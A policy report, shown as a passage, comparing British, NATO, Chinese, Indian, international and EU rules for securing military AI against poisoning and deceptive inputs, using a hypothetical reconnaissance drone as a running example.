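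The Ministry of Defence piloted the replacement, Secure by Design, with 40 programmes and then made it compulsory for new ones (Ministry of Defence, *Secure by Design*, 2023). The full rules are in a security manual, JSP 440. A contractor that needs the manual must ask its contracting authority for the parts relevant to its work (Ministry of Defence, *Release of JSP 440 to Industry*). The most detailed public account is the ministry's *Secure by Design Requirements* (2023), a notice to suppliers that explicitly covers weapons.

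If the British Army wanted the reconnaissance drone, the official sponsoring it would first record its purpose, operators and data, and its suppliers' role, and have someone assess the main cyber risks. The senior responsible owner, who is accountable for the programme, would then set a "risk appetite", the amount of risk the drone may carry. The delivery team would choose controls to keep the risk within that limit. The team could, but would not have to, use NIST's SP 800-53, the American catalogue on which the Pentagon's is based.

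The team keeps a register of every risk, its owner and the controls against it, and reviews the risks at least every three months. Before the drone handles ministry data or enters service, the team leader must show the senior responsible owner and a cyber security assessor that the remaining risk is within the limit. The assessors, who replaced the accreditors, judge independently whether the team has followed the policy. However, the notice gives them no explicit power to keep a system out of service and does not specify what happens if an assessor and a senior responsible owner disagree.

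This arrangement makes it hard for a programme's leaders to leave security to others or neglect it after approval. But the senior responsible owner also has to deliver the drone on time, which creates a conflict of interest. Using a separate authorising official is meant to avoid this conflict.

Teams also score themselves with a ministry tool and must review the scores at least every three months, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design* guidance on security culture. American contractors' self-assessments proved unreliable, and British teams have similar reasons to score themselves generously. As a safeguard, internal auditors and specialist cyber teams must have access to the risk register so they can challenge overly optimistic entries, though this depends on their having time to read it.

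The notice's rules on contracts and test results are firmer. Contracts must include security requirements for the system's whole life, which some American weapon contracts have lacked, and the right to terminate after a breach. Teams must also make their test findings available to assessors, who look for the same flaw across the armed forces and should notice if, for example, the drone and a naval sensor share a faulty image library.

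### The directive on dependable AI

The Secure by Design notice does not mention AI. The Ministry of Defence's rules for AI models are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Ministry staff must follow the directive throughout a system's life, and suppliers must follow it through their contracts. It covers object recognition for reconnaissance, such as the drone's model, and tools that support command decisions. It excludes AI office assistants if their outputs pose little risk.

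JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones, which makes it easier to interpret than the Pentagon's Tailoring Guide. Among other things, staff must:

- analyse conventional security risks and the danger that an enemy will use misleading inputs to make the model give wrong answers
- include the security of the training data in that analysis, because of the risk of poisoning
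- document the origin of all data used for training and testing
- tell the person who owns the risk about every known vulnerability that remains

Britain requires teams to analyse evasion attacks but, unlike the Pentagon's 2024 test manual, does not explicitly require testers to try them. The British directive JSP 936 requires tests across the "operational design domain", the conditions for which designers built the system, and evidence that the system behaves safely outside it. For a drone that identifies tanks, the domain might be daylight flights below one kilometre in temperate weather. A tank with a deceptive pattern on its roof, seen at noon from 800 metres, seems to be inside that domain. A team could test the drone in fog, in snow and at dusk without testing it against such a pattern. The directive warns that enemy action may push a system outside its domain, but it leaves teams to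 decide which attacks to try.

Several other rules would help with problems that the American rules handle less clearly. A model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as that data, so a company could not keep weights learned from secret photographs on an ordinary office server. After retraining, testers must check old behaviour as well as new. A team that buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle that uses AI must identify how military use differs and test the AI for any loss of performance.

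Before reusing an existing model, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have enough information about its weaknesses and the assumptions behind it. This would be difficult for the drone because its contractor started from a model in a public repository, and the publisher may never have recorded where the training images came from. Missing records would not necessarily rule the model out, since JSP 936 lets a team depart from a requirement it cannot meet if it assesses and manages the extra risk. But the directive also forbids adopting AI where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk.

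JSP 936 allows a team that replaces a person with AI to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. This comparison is fair for accidental errors but weaker for attacks. A paint pattern that fools one drone will probably fool every drone running the same AI model, whereas a hundred human analysts will not all make the same mistake.

#### Who approves the AI

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that it has suitable processes and people. The organisation's board must send a yearly statement of assurance, backed by evidence, to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

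Who approves an individual use of AI depends on its ethical risk, which is rated by the likelihood and severity of harm. The organisation can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers.

The rating is based on the risk that would remain if all the safeguards worked as intended. Suppose the drone's team considers deception by painted tanks a major risk, then plans for an analyst to check each sighting and lowers the rating to moderate. The Army itself can now approve the drone, even if nobody has measured how many errors a tired analyst catches. It would be safer to lower the rating only for safeguards that testers have tried under attack.

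The table compares the British route with the American one.

| Stage | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The senior responsible owner sets a risk appetite | Ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability determine a starting list of controls |
| Choosing controls | The team picks a suitable framework | The team tailors a prescribed catalogue and records deviations |
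| Attacks on the model | Staff must analyse poisoning and misleading inputs | The Tailoring Guide gives advice, and the 2024 manual requires operational testers to try such attacks |
| Independent check | A cyber security assessor reviews the team's work | An assessor checks the controls and reports to the authorising official |
| Security decision | The senior responsible owner is accountable | The authorising official signs or refuses |
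| Higher approval | Depends on the ethical risk of the AI | Three senior officials review some autonomous weapons |
| After approval | Risk reviews at least every three months | Control reviews at least once a year, with a move towards constant monitoring |

The British system could respond faster to a new attack. Its higher reviews can also cover an unarmed drone or a command system, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. The American system produces a clearer record of who accepted which weakness and relies less on the judgement of the team that wants the weapon.

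### How well Britain is carrying out its rules

The cover note to JSP 936 calls the directive an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Teams that cannot meet a requirement are to understand the risk and plan how they will comply, so a "must" in the directive may not require immediate compliance.

The Ministry of Defence's progress report *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) described responsible AI in the ministry as being at a "formative stage". Seventeen organisations had appointed a responsible officer, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The biggest problem across all their statements of assurance was a shortage of qualified staff. The officers do not develop, test or certify systems, so a statement can accurately describe an organisation's committees and training but provide little evidence of whether an enemy could fool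 its drones.

The same report found that organisations needed more consistent contract terms, and that weak buyers risked duplicating one another's work. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) record a reminder that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets need to cover training and technical assurance. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre published a handbook for people who build and supply AI under JSP 936, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

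In February 2025 an official admitted in the Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design* (2025) that the Secure by Design policy "didn't completely answer the users' questions", and announced new guidance. Two months later Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, listed unsolved problems in its *Secure by Design Problem Book* (2025). The hardest may be that the ministry and its suppliers each have reasons to withhold information the other needs. The ministry cannot always tell suppliers which threats it expects, because the information would also help an enemy, and suppliers may be unable to share technical evidence because of export rules or trade secrets. An assessor might therefore have to judge the drone's model without seeing how the contractor trained it.

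Dstl also asks how to preserve security knowledge when a weapon outlasts the engineers who designed it, and how to combine British risk decisions with those of allies during an operation. It describes Britain's capability to research such problems as weak. However, the page introducing Dstl's *Secure by Design Problem Book* reports that teams now think about security much earlier and more often. In *Secure by Design* (2025), an August post marking the policy's second anniversary, the Ministry of Defence's director of cyber defence also claimed significant progress but gave no figures.

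#### Parliament and the auditors

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) called responsibility for AI across defence "diffuse" and doubted whether JSP 936 would make the services' approaches more coherent. It noted that the ministry had missed its 2022 target for a cloud service able to hold secret data. Without one, developers have fewer secure places to train models on classified material. The committee also cited the Public Accounts Committee's 2023 finding that the ministry was struggling to deliver its largest digital programmes.

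But the Defence Committee's main complaint was that the ministry moved too slowly and avoided risk. One AI company told the inquiry that certifying small firms' computer systems was "a key blocker" to using even moderately sensitive data. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the ministry has since sped up its purchasing, with a three-month route for software and AI since April 2026, compared with a previous average of 6.5 years. Three months leaves time for about one of the quarterly risk reviews before the ministry buys a system. In May, the trade association techUK (2026) wrote that oversight remained fragmented, with no single approved framework for models.

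Auditors have published more about ordinary government computers than about weapons. The National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* reported significant gaps in the resilience of 58 critical systems, and found that one in three government cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff. Computing's *UK ‘falling significantly behind’ cybersecurity goals, NAO* says the audit covered systems with the "official" classification, so it is poor evidence about secret networks or drones. The staffing figure is more relevant to defence, because the Ministry of Defence needs people with the same skills. Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn* reports that the Public Accounts Committee later found "multiple fundamental control failures" in departments' risk management and response planning.

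In 2024 the Ministry of Defence had 11 old systems with the worst security rating, more than any other department, according to TechRadar's *UK Ministry of Defense has the worst rated IT security in Whitehall*. In 2022 it had promised that its critical functions would be "significantly hardened" by 2026 and that it would be resilient to all known vulnerabilities by 2030, as ITPro's *Ministry of Defence pledges resilience to all known vulnerabilities* reported. It is unconfirmed whether the ministry met the first target. Ministers have told Parliament little about its progress. In December 2025 one replied that the ministry reviews its resilience under a government-wide scheme and reports yearly to the Cabinet Office (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025). Two months later another declined on security grounds to discuss an AI project for cyber defence (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Warfare*,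 2026).

### NATO

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use for military AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle covers security and calls for testing a system's safety, security and robustness throughout its life. The public summary of NATO's 2021 AI strategy warns that others will try to exploit flaws in allied AI, and urges members to protect it from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage".

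NATO's principles are political commitments. Each member applies them through its own rules, and NATO cannot penalise a government that applies them badly. JSP 936, for example, describes its principles as closely aligned with NATO's, but it binds British staff because the Ministry of Defence issued it. NATO's technical standards also depend on members agreeing to adopt them.

NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 and asked it to write a certification standard for responsible AI, originally by the end of 2023. In November 2024 JSP 936 described the standard as still under development, and it is unconfirmed whether the board has since finished it. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 put more emphasis on generative AI and called for a network of testing facilities across the alliance. Shared facilities could help small members that have no AI red team of their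 own. They would be more useful with a common standard, because test results from one country are of limited value to officials in another who don't know what the testers tried.

NATO's rules on classified information are stricter. Members have agreed to protect such information to common minimum standards, and any system that handles it needs security accreditation. The accreditation rule should have applied to the version of Palantir's Maven Smart System that NATO bought in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs its military operations. NATO said the purchase took only six months from defining the requirement. The contract's security terms do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell who may change the models, whether NATO can test an update before accepting it, or how soon Palantir must report an intrusion. Accreditation should protect the information in the system,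 but it would not by itself show whether a planted document could distort the summaries the system produces.

*The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), published by JAPCC, a multinational air power centre, offers officers practical guidance but includes a disclaimer that it does not represent NATO policy. The risks it covers include adversarial manipulation and the difficulty of certifying adaptive systems.

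### China

China has published no military counterpart to JSP 936 or the Pentagon's test manuals. Its main civilian laws on cybersecurity and data leave the protection of military networks and data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The commission's detailed rules are mostly secret.

New Chinese regulations on testing military equipment took effect in 2022. State media described a sequence of performance tests, operational tests and further evaluation in service, similar to the American one. The regulations' full text is not public, and it is unclear from the published descriptions whether testers must try to poison or deceive a model.

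China has been more open in diplomacy. In a position paper for UN weapons talks in December 2021, it urged states to make military AI more secure, reliable and controllable, to improve their ability to assess its security, and to protect the data it uses. The paper sets out what governments should do, but a Chinese drone manufacturer could not use it as a test specification.

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by Chinese military writers. The writers worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and sensors, inadequate testing and AI systems that commanders could not trust. Many of these are also American concerns, which is unsurprising since both countries use similar kinds of model.

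These articles suggest that Chinese specialists understand the problem, but they do not show whether Chinese forces have solved it. Academics may exaggerate a weakness to win research money, or may repeat concerns from American publications, and the most sensitive work would not appear in an open journal. The articles also do not show who can refuse a Chinese weapon on security grounds, or whether anyone ever has.

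### India

In October 2024, India launched its Evaluating Trustworthy AI framework, with guidelines for the armed forces. The framework has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. At the launch, General Anil Chauhan, then chief of defence staff, stressed that military AI must both work as intended and withstand attacks by adversaries.

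India's framework puts robustness and security in one evaluation scheme, which should make it clearer than in the American system who has to test for painted tanks. But its principles and criteria do not by themselves give anyone the power to reject a weapon, and it is unconfirmed whether India has applied the framework to a weapon or made a passing result a condition of purchase.

### International declarations

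The most specific international wording on hacking, also among the oldest, is in the 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons endorsed in 2019 by the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who include the United States, China, Russia and India. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security and safeguards including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". The principles are not legally binding, and states need only consider these safeguards, but rival powers have at least agreed that the problem exists.

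The 2023 US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers more systems because it is not limited to weapons. It calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing" of the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI across its whole life. It also says governments should be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, and should check that models which keep learning have not lost critical safety features. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but China, Russia and India have not. The declaration does not provide for inspections or require endorsing states to publish their test results.

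The separate summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced broader texts, but support from the largest powers has declined. The United States and China both backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The 2024 blueprint from Seoul recognised risks from design flaws, biased data and malicious use. About 60 countries endorsed it, but China did not. The final document of the third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, encourages risk assessments and robust testing. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, and the United States and China were not among them.

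The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of military AI and asked governments for their views. In a follow-up resolution in 2025, it arranged further discussions in Geneva. Both resolutions are recommendations, and neither sets a security test.

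Governments have reasons to keep such texts vague. They will not publish how to defeat their weapons, and a detailed treaty on model security would soon be out of date. Verification would also be much harder than counting missiles, because an army could replace a model file hours after an inspector approved it. But states could share some things without exposing a weapon, such as methods for recording the origin of training data or a hotline for reporting that a third party may have hijacked a drone.

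### The European Union's exemptions

The EU's AI Act does not apply to the drone because it excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its article on cybersecurity for high-risk systems would otherwise be unusually relevant, since it calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality.

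The EU AI Act's preamble gives two main reasons for excluding military AI: national security remains the responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties, and public international law is a more suitable framework for AI used in lethal force. The first is a serious legal constraint, but the second is less convincing for cybersecurity, because the law of armed conflict governs whom soldiers may attack and with what precautions, not how contractors should protect training photographs.

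Civil society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, objected chiefly to the national security part of the exemption because they feared that governments would use the label to avoid safeguards on surveillance. If the drone's contractor also sold the vehicle detector to a border police force, that use could bring the detector under the Act. The contractor might then, oddly, have to protect the police version against poisoning more thoroughly than the exempt version that guides artillery.

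The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It has a similar exemption for products developed or modified exclusively for defence or national security, and for those designed specifically to process classified information. Its preamble encourages but does not require member states to give such products at least equal protection.

However, the Act still covers the many weapon parts that are ordinary commercial products. If a European army bought a standard laptop for its ground station, the manufacturer would have to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, under a duty that applies from December 2027. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to give early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The law largely exempts volunteers who publish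 free software without selling it, so these duties might not cover the library that decodes the drone's camera images.

Secrecy is a good reason to keep weapons out of the civilian reporting system, because a central record of unpatched flaws in European missiles would be a prime target for spies. It does not justify omitting the security requirements themselves, since a defence ministry could copy the AI Act's list of attacks into its contracts and have the results reported only to its own assessors.
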